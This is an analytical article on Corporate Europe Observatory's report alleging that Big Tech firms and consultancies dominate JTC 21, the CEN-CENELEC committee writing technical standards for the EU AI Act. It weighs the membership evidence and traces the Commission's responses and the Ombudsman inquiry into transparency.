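# Corporate Europe Observatory's report on Big Tech and the EU AI Act's technical standards

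## What do the AI Act's technical standards do, and who writes them?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* is a January 2025 report about the committee that writes technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. The group, which researches and campaigns on corporate lobbying in Brussels, argued that large technology companies and consultancies dominate the committee and push it towards light standards that are hard to enforce.

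The AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves many others largely unregulated, and places its main requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

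The Act calls a company that puts a high-risk system on the market a "provider". Providers have to manage risks and data quality, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but gives no figure. The duties are deliberately vague because the EU has tended since 1985 to put only "essential requirements" for products into law and leave the technical detail to standards.

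### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It gains special legal force only when the Commission cites it by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the AI system breaks the law.

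The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. An authority with good evidence can still overturn the presumption.

Providers do not have to use these standards, but suppose two firms sell similar software for sorting job applications. If the first follows the cited standard, an authority that doubts its product has to prove its case. If the second relies on its own methods, it must work out what "appropriate" data management or "acceptable" risk means, gather evidence, and persuade the authority that its reading was right. Few legal departments would choose the second position without a strong reason. Providers of most high-risk systems also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, which makes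 a detailed text to check against even more useful.

Corporate Europe Observatory therefore expects most companies to follow the standards. That seems reasonable, though there is little evidence yet from practice. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, took legal effect only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

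### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, which has five working groups that draft the standards and a plenary where national delegations meet. Slides by the committee's secretariat, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list participants from organisations in more than 20 countries. The Commission left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

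The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. It issued one for AI in May 2023, which CEN and CENELEC accepted, and issued an amended version in 2025, after the Act had become law. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The Commission consults several outside groups before it submits a request, but it alone decides what to ask for.

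Experts join the working groups that draft the standards by applying through their national standards body. They speak for themselves and their employers and do not represent their country. The groups work by consensus, so an expert's influence depends on argument, stamina and, often, having a text ready to propose. Consensus also gives determined objectors some power to delay the work. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, noted that disagreement over which work to start and its scope had tested the committees' procedures and caused delays.

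European Commission officials also attend these meetings. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, the Commission listed seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. Five came from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law and review drafts, but they do not write the drafts and cannot vote.

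Four stakeholder organisations also have a right to take part, and EU money to help them do it:

- Small Business Standards, for small and medium-sized firms
- ANEC, for consumers
- ECOS, for the environment
- ETUC, the European trade union confederation, for workers

Officials and campaigners often call these four organisations "Annex III organisations", after an annex to the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation (the AI Act has an unrelated Annex III). None of them can vote on the standards, but they can contribute to the work. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is responsible for some of the most important texts in the programme. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed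 to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

Limited funding restricts what they can do with these positions. The European Commission put its average yearly grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, with €1.65 million for Small Business Standards under a different type of grant. It cited its own evaluation, which found that EU funding mostly offsets the groups' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory called the funding often insufficient. Both can be true, since a grant may cover a group's existing costs but pay for very few experts. ETUC's grant has to cover all its standardisation work, including AI, and its representative Natalia Giorgi described following the meetings and consolidating feedback as a full-time job.

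When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to comments from any interested party. National standards bodies run this public enquiry, and even a charity or small firm that never joined JTC 21 can object to a clause. The responsible working group then has to deal with the comments, but commenters have no veto, and the people who decide how to respond include those who wrote the clause.

The members of CEN and CENELEC then approve or reject the text in the Formal Vote, in which only the national standards bodies vote. Each body settles its position in a "mirror committee", a national committee that follows the work of JTC 21, and its delegates must stick to that position in the plenary. National bodies can block a standard at this stage if enough of them vote against it, but the Commission and the four funded organisations cannot.

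Companies have no vote in their own name, but their employees sit on the mirror committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them. Members of a working group help to shape the text of a standard, while members of a mirror committee help to decide a country's vote on it.

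CEN and CENELEC changed parts of this routine in October 2025 because the standards were late. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note, lists cutting the number of stages among the measures. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that groups of selected experts would finalise the delayed drafts, and that several key people involved opposed the move. For those drafts, the choice of experts may matter more than the make-up of the full working group.

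The Commission assesses each finished standard and can decline to cite it. Its AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre, checks the text against criteria that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard should be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A trial assessment of all existing drafts in February 2025 found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

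The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. It can therefore reject a standard that falls short of the Act. But where the Act is vague, several quite different standards might pass, and the drafters and national bodies will have chosen between them. The Commission's observers can try to influence that choice earlier by saying in meetings what is likely to fail.

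If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard and the presumption of conformity begins. The EU's highest court treats cited standards as part of EU law. A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A union or consumer group that considers a cited standard too weak cannot formally object itself and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

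### Bias, and the trouble with standardising fundamental rights

Harmonised standards for toys cover durability, flammability and chemicals, among other things. They too involve value judgements, such as how quickly a toy may burn, but a laboratory can measure the burning, and people mostly agree about what the harm is. The AI Act's standards are also meant to show compliance with fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observed that the EU had not used harmonised standards for this purpose before.

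Bias in training data illustrates the difficulty. Article 10 requires providers to examine their datasets for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. The Commission's 2023 request asked for procedures to detect and address biases, including "proxy discrimination", where a seemingly neutral fact such as a postcode stands in for ethnicity or another protected trait.

Suppose a firm trains a hiring tool on an employer's past ratings of applicants. The test data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the employer rated 300 of the men and 200 of the women as suitable. A tool that reproduces the ratings perfectly will shortlist those 500 people. It meets one common measure of fairness, because every applicant rated suitable is shortlisted regardless of sex, but fails another, because it shortlists 30% of the men and only 20% of the women. The firm could equalise the rates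 by shortlisting 250 of each, but it would then reject 50 men whom the employer rated suitable and accept 50 women whom the employer did not. Whether this corrects an unfairness or creates one depends largely on whether the old ratings were prejudiced, which cannot be determined from the dataset alone.

A standard can require the firm to record where the ratings came from, compare the results for men and women, calculate both measures, try out remedies and document what it did. Many firms would probably not do all of this unprompted. But a gap of ten percentage points remains after the last step, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The standard's drafters make that decision for the whole EU if they set a limit; otherwise, the firm that sells the tool makes it.

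Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can "tick all the boxes" while "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards tend to focus on process and said this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The presumption of conformity makes the problem worse, because a firm that completed every step is presumed to comply with the law.

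The legal scholars Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that CEN and CENELEC could easily produce text that is too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive to fit the many settings in which companies use AI. They doubt that the drafters can find a comfortable middle way. They also question the legitimacy of the process, because standards bodies must either settle contested questions themselves, arguably without a mandate, or seek consensus among interests that may never agree. The two documents on data and bias that JTC 21 had approved by July 2025, neither of them a full standard, avoided addressing these questions directly.

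There are still serious arguments for using standards. Giorgi objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights, but accepted that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex. Davis and Schmidt add that general legal language stays relevant longer in a fast-moving field, that standards give companies legal certainty, and that critics of the approach have found it hard to offer an alternative. The European Commission stresses that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, many of whom work for companies that sell such systems. In its view, conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs.

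This is a good argument for involving industry in writing the standards, but a much weaker one for letting it decide how much discrimination is tolerable, which takes no special engineering knowledge. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the choice of how to measure bias largely determines who benefits, as the hiring example shows. The Commission could make some of these decisions itself by issuing "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act allows when standards are missing or deficient. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules on when to use common specifications in general. Officials who wrote such specifications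 would answer to the public more directly than JTC 21 does, though they would probably need many of the same experts.

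## What evidence did the report give that large technology companies dominate?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. Its researchers found most of their sample by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other users clearly described as involved, and a few whose role they found in other online material, such as conference speaker profiles. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Hallensleben, Giorgi, Shrishak and Dornier spoke under their own names. Several others spoke anonymously and made many of the strongest allegations.

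This was probably the best method available to an outsider. The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants, and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids members to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. An interviewee from a non-profit thought the rules were so broad that they prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025), a member list and minutes exist, but only members can see them, for reasons of data protection and copyright. The Commission said anyone could ask to join through a national body. A researcher who joined could have seen the list, but would also have had to follow the code of conduct.

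### Counting the committee

The group identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not in any published category | 29 | 20% |

The report's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory did not say who the other 29 people were. Some probably worked for public authorities or standards bodies, which also send people to the committee.

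More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European companies, in sectors ranging from telecoms to medical devices. Most of these companies had only one person on the list, although Philips and the testing firm DEKRA had two each. Nearly a quarter of the representatives worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Huawei, the only Chinese company Corporate Europe Observatory found, also had four.

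The group counted former employees separately: one from Microsoft, two from Google, two from Huawei and six from IBM. But in the Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet gave a figure of "at least three" for Google, which seems to include the two people who had recently left.

Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google together had about 11 current employees in the sample, or 8%. Including former employees raises this to 20 people, or 14%, but someone who used to work for IBM may no longer have a reason to defend its interests. If these companies dominate JTC 21, they must do so by being more active, better coordinated or better placed than everyone else. A headcount cannot show that, so the report's case depends mostly on what participants told the researchers.

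The sample was also incomplete. The European Commission, which can see the full list, told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. Suppose there were exactly 200, including all 143 people in the sample. The share working for companies or consultancies would then be 39% (78 of 200) if none of the 57 missing members did, and 67.5% (135 of 200) if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the sample alone does not establish that companies and consultancies had a majority.

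The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to reveal themselves online. This seems doubtful, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant has less to gain. On the other hand, the list could underrepresent large companies if they prefer their staff to be discreet. The group could not confirm every member, though several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

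The Commission provided better evidence of a corporate majority when it acknowledged in its reply that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It gave no figures and did not say whether it counted consultants as industry.

Mélanie Gornet, the academic whose work on fundamental rights the group had cited, had a complete list of the people registered in the JTC 21 working group drafting a central standard on trustworthy AI. She had joined the working group through France's AFNOR. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), she counted 218 people on the list. It gave their names, email addresses and national bodies, but she still had to look up their employers online.

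Gornet classed three in four members as private sector, but she counted everyone outside government and universities as private, including consumer organisations, trade unions and standards bodies. Her narrower figure is more useful here, as it shows that transnational companies, including the technology giants, made up almost a third of the members. This figure covers only one working group, which Gornet thought was probably the largest.

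Her count also suggests that the total of 200 members used in the calculation above was a conservative estimate. If JTC 21 had 218 members, the possible corporate share in the group's data would range from 36% to 70%.

### The national committees

A few standards bodies publish the members of their mirror committees, which gave Corporate Europe Observatory more reliable data than LinkedIn could. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the press release for the report, gives the share of experts representing corporate interests as 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

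The French committee included several people from each of Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 18% of its members were academics and researchers and 4% came from civil society. The British standards body still takes part in European standardisation despite Brexit. Only two of the 89 members of its AI committee came from civil society, while about a quarter represented large corporations or multinationals, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and Meta. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

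These lists support the claim that civil society is weaker at national level, where the votes are, than in JTC 21 itself. They are less clear evidence about Big Tech, since "industry" includes many kinds of companies. They also cover only three of the roughly 25 participating countries (the total comes from a slide presentation, Hallensleben 2025).

Membership lists may be a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the group that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that around fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. Many of the others monitored the work for their employers, and some publicised their role online without contributing.

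If that estimate is roughly right, a company with four full-time specialists could have far more influence than its 3% share of the group's sample suggests. The group counted Microsoft among the few active participants but had no attendance or drafting records to show how much of the work Microsoft did.

### Coordination, consultants and the cost of taking part

The group's main allegation about numbers is that a multinational can place employees in several national bodies and have them back each other up. Shrishak said that in Google's position he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere". An anonymous expert described hearing very similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then discovering that they all had the same line manager. Dornier, speaking on the record, also reported seeing an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same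 company who represented a different country.

Gornet heard a very similar account in the interviews for *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024). An academic told her about presenting a proposal and having seven people from different countries object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. The two accounts are so alike that they may come from the same witness, in which case they should count only once. But other experts told Gornet that they had seen this kind of behaviour too. The interview study was published two months before *Bias baked in*, so publicity about the group's report cannot have influenced the interviewees' answers.

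This coordination matters because JTC 21 works by consensus. Seven objections from seven countries look like broad opposition, so the chair may conclude that a proposal has failed. If everyone in the room knew that the objectors shared an employer, the chair could reasonably treat their objections as a single objection.

Corporate Europe Observatory says participants in JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country. Gornet found that this was true of plenaries, but that most working groups had come to expect people to show their employer too. This makes coordination easier to spot in the working groups, where the drafting takes place.

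Consultants on the committee can name their consultancy without naming the client. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not establish whose interests they represented. Its sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. The group offered no contract or named client to support this, but one of Gornet's industry interviewees described the same practice and complained that nobody knows whom such a consultant is working for. The interviewee said both Chinese and American companies did this, and thought the Chinese ones did it more.

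Taking part also requires money and time. National bodies usually charge companies a membership fee, and experts typically cover their own travel to meetings. One of Gornet's interviewees spent about 300 hours a year on a single working group, and others treated standardisation as a full-time job. Large companies can pay people to do this, while academics often do it on top of their normal work. Some receive EU-funded grants, but Gornet's interviewees disagreed about how much these helped. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

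This part of the report has good independent support. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, consulted experts for its discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), and most of them identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time required. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI and reported an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. Kilian runs an AI-testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so complaints about unequal influence also come from parts of the industry.

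Large technology companies do not always act together, and other groups use some of the same methods. Gornet's interviewees described Chinese companies siding with academics to block American proposals. Civil society experts also told her that they sometimes agreed on a strategy before meetings, and that they tried to contribute as much text as possible. The companies differ mainly in scale, since a consumer group cannot place employees in ten national bodies.

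### Delegation heads and plenary hosts

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release identified these as the German, British and Irish delegations. The employees had to stick to their national bodies' positions, so Microsoft did not gain three votes, but the group's interviewees still thought the role influential. One said that a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object", or ask for clarification at the right moment. Gornet's interviewees added that plenary debates sometimes move beyond what the national bodies have prepared for, so heads of delegation have to improvise. This influence is therefore plausible, but the group gave no example of a decision it had affected.

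Microsoft and the Irish standards body also hosted the February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the plenary after Dublin. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence about what ends up in the standards, though it may earn a company some goodwill.

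### Drafts that start at the international level

The group's most specific evidence concerns SC 42, the AI standards committee run by ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards or use them as a starting point. According to a progress chart JTC 21 published in autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards it was developing were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC standards.

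The group found a named editor for seven of these international standards. Six of the editors represented companies, with Microsoft staff editing two of the standards and IBM staff editing one. The chair of SC 42 was a vice-president of Huawei's research and development arm, and people from companies convened several of the subcommittee's working groups. The four funded stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to take part at the international level, so their first chance to object may come when a text reaches JTC 21. By then, other experts may have spent years on it.

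An editor gathers comments, steers the drafting and helps decide which wording everyone else has to argue against, but still needs consensus. Shrishak described a similar advantage in JTC 21's own drafting, which often begins with an open call for contributions. A company with an internal AI policy can offer it as a first draft, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it will be for the company to comply.

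The definition of risk shows how a starting text can matter. An expert active in both committees told the group that SC 42's definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against "opportunity and profit". The expert said nobody had challenged it until JTC 21 had to consider it for a text supporting a law. This supports the group's view that company-led drafting produced a definition unsuited to the AI Act. But it also shows that JTC 21's members could recognise and resist the problem, as they did in the dispute over another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

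The group's fifth complaint was about a different process, the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, where model developers had their own workshops that other stakeholders could not attend.

### Tracing a clause to a company

The group did not trace any clause in a JTC 21 draft to a company's text. Suppose a draft allowed each provider to choose its own measure of bias. Showing that a particular company was responsible would take at least the following:

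- the company's written contribution or internal policy, with wording close to the clause
- earlier drafts, to show that the wording appeared after the company proposed it
- the comments and minutes, to show who supported it and who objected
- a stricter alternative that the working group considered and dropped

Even then, one would have to check whether other members had wanted the same thing for their own reasons. Gornet found that industry experts tended to favour standards that let companies set their own limits and document their choices. Some civil society experts wanted something similar, because they did not think a standards body should decide how much harm to fundamental rights is acceptable. Mostly university computer scientists pushed for detailed technical requirements. A vague clause on bias could therefore result from company lobbying or from a much wider reluctance to set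 a limit.

Gornet's interviewees came closer to describing how companies shape the text. An industry expert told her that "when you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying". Another said that winning as many countries as possible over to their view would help their business, but that expert ran a small company. Experts from universities, small firms and consumer organisations accused large companies of removing important keywords from drafts and blocking technical contributions. One cited an international standard that defined "performance" simply as a measurable result, which would be of little use to a company trying to comply with the AI Act or an authority enforcing it.

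These are serious allegations from people who were in the meetings, but nobody can check the claims against the drafts because Gornet chose not to name the companies. Ten of her 16 interviewees had also joined through AFNOR, and she noted that many seemed to use the interviews to promote their own position in an ongoing dispute. The same caution applies to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, some of whom may have been the same people.

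Many of the records needed to settle the matter probably exist. JTC 21's secretariat uploads minutes to its online platform after each meeting, and editors compile the comments on each draft. Gornet's interviewees thought it possible to reconstruct a decision from these records, although some compared the work to an investigation. For now, only members can attempt it, and the code of conduct restricts what they can reveal about each other.

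## How did the Commission, the standards bodies and the Ombudsman respond?

While finishing its report, Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission written questions on 19 December 2024. The Commission answered on 8 January 2025, and the group published the answers with the report. Two of the group's representatives met Commission officials a week later.

The European Commission accepted that industry had a majority in JTC 21 but called this "a functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need input from industry. It added that experts from civil society, especially in law and fundamental rights, were "clearly more numerous" than in standards work for other safety laws. Besides ANEC and ETUC, it named 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms.

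The comparison with other safety laws is probably fair, but it is a weak test, because one would expect a committee that deals with fundamental rights to include more discrimination lawyers than a committee on flammable toys. The defence of industry expertise also didn't fully answer the group's question, which was how the Commission prevented capture by a few large companies. Experts from fifty different firms could supply the same technical knowledge without giving any one firm much control.

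The Commission also said it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. It said it could only decide whether to endorse the result, and it had already made such a judgement on ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. That standard addresses risks to the organisation using it, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission later confirmed that it had ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. This is good evidence that its review can stop an unsuitable text, at least when the mismatch with the law is this clear.

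### What CEN and CENELEC disclosed

JTC 21's secretariat had not answered the group's request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC explained their rules about a year later, in a statement attached to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. Their internal regulations allow only the bodies cooperating in the work to see working documents until the public enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC stressed that they had made significant efforts to inform the public, "beyond what was customary for other standards". They listed a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which ETUC coordinates and which has about 500 subscribers. A notice in the November 2025 edition, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. This outreach can help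 people follow the programme and find a way to join it, but not find out who proposed a clause or who that person works for.

The code of conduct is somewhat narrower than the group's interviewees suggested. As the Commission quoted it, participants may not reveal others' identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have "prior consent". This resembles the usual rule for off-the-record meetings. CEN and CENELEC could therefore keep the rule and still ask experts, when they register, for permission to publish their names and employers.

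### A survey with the opposite result

In January 2025 the Commission had no official figures on whom the experts represented, but said ETUC's task group on inclusiveness was working on them. On 14 March the task group sent out a questionnaire asking people in JTC 21's working groups about their nationality, gender and interests. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

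That is hard to reconcile with the 55% that Corporate Europe Observatory attributed to companies and consultancies, and with the Commission's statement two months before the survey that industry was in the majority. The Commission did not explain the difference. It gave no response rate or breakdown and did not define "independents". The results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login.

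A low or uneven response rate could explain the result. For example, in a committee of 200 with 120 members from industry, industry has 60% of the seats. If 60 of those members and 64 of the other 80 respond, 52% of the answers come from outside industry. Civil society experts may well have been keener to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness, particularly one from a trade union.

The categories could matter just as much. Academics, civil society and the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory left uncategorised made up 65 of its 143 names, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants on its list had described themselves as independent, that share would have become a majority. A self-employed consultant might reasonably do so, even with a large technology company as a client.

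Without the categories and the response rate, the survey is weaker evidence than the Commission's statement in January, which concerned a list its officials could see. There is no reason to think the task group wanted to make industry look less dominant, and its members presumably saw room for improvement, since they went on to propose measures to improve inclusiveness. Even if the survey is right, companies could still have held almost half the seats, and the Commission's summary does not give the number held by large technology companies.

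### The request for documents and the complaint

On 12 May 2025 the group sent the Commission a paper it had commissioned from an external lawyer, who argued that standard-setting must respect the EU's principles on the rule of law, including transparency. The same day, the group used the EU's access-to-documents law to request the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. It also asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

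The Commission did not reply until 28 August. It said the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider but did not. It had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission later pointed out that the complaint mentioned neither the pending request nor the meeting in January.

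The answer about the minutes was rather narrow. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in the responsible unit could open JTC 21's folders on the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes, so those officials could presumably read minutes that the Commission did not "receive". It is fair to ask whether the Commission therefore legally held the minutes, and a request for reconsideration might have forced an answer.

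The Commission had a better case on affiliations, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. But Gornet had found the employers of people on a similar list by looking them up online, so the information was obtainable.

In its complaint, the group asked for four changes:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and disclose their clients.
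- The minutes and working documents of committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She asked 13 questions and requested several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". The Commission at first continued to deny responsibility, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*.

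### Are the drafts part of EU law?

The main case law is two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), which began as a dispute over building stone in Ireland, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law even though a private organisation had written it. It referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and its check on final drafts before publication. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards formed part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

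Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process that produces such standards should also be open. It said the public has an overriding interest in knowing who employs the people drafting rules that affect fundamental rights.

The European Commission softened its earlier position in its reply of 12 February 2026. It said the group had quoted its denial of responsibility incompletely. It accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but not that it was responsible for the technical content. It listed improvements made since the 2016 ruling, including a guide to European standardisation, but the version of the guide it cited dates from 2015.

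The Commission conceded less on transparency. In its view, a draft is not yet EU law because it has no legal effect before citation, and minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not EU law either. It concluded that the 2024 ruling created no overriding public interest in disclosing any of these documents. It said that without such an interest it had to refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

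The point about legal effect seems right, since nobody gains a presumption of conformity from a draft. But the public may still have a strong interest in seeing how the draft came about. Anjinho made a similar point on 30 April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter asking for further talks. She wrote that the Court had ruled on finished standards and "did not take a position" on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The 2024 ruling therefore leaves open whether the group has a right to these documents.

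The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for nearly finished drafts, which people could use for free instead of buying the final versions from national standards bodies. It is much harder to see who would have bought the minutes or a list of employers. The Commission also accepts that it must disclose a standard once it becomes part of EU law, which limits how much income can be protected by keeping the drafts secret.

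When the Commission replied, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. EN 18286 took legal effect eight months later. By the Commission's reasoning, the public is now entitled to the text of that standard, but not to the records of its drafting.

### Would expert-group rules exclude industry?

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted CEN and CENELEC to follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the European Commission on policy. The Commission objected that this would shut out AI providers, because one of those rules requires members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It also argued that expert groups and standards bodies do different work, and that CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, decide their own rules of procedure.

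None of the four changes in the complaint would ban conflicts of interest. Such a ban would make little sense in a committee that needs people who build AI systems. The group wanted experts to disclose their interests, which an engineer from Microsoft can do while staying on the committee. The Commission's rules are also more flexible than its answer suggests. They require independence from people it appoints in a personal capacity, but they let companies and trade associations join expert groups openly as representatives of an interest.

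The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership was that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Some companies might send fewer experts if competitors could see which standards they were working on, and personal data are also a reasonable concern. However, the French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish the members of their AI committees, apparently without driving companies away. CEN and CENELEC could also publish the number of experts from each employer without naming the experts. Those figures would be enough to check most of Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about numbers, but checking its claims about consultants would also require the consultants to name their clients.

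### The Ombudsman's decision

In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho praised the Commission's "constructive engagement" and said its reply had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to make it inclusive. She remained concerned about transparency, and asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

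The Commission's reply suggests that it has at least some means of increasing disclosure. Its standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have ensured appropriate representation of small firms and societal groups. The Commission could ask them to include figures by type of employer and then publish those figures. It could also write stronger disclosure terms into future requests, although CEN and CENELEC would have to accept them.

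The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation.

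She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. Two days later her office announced the outcome under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which emphasizes the request more than the finding. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and a finding of no maladministration puts less pressure on it than a critical one would have.

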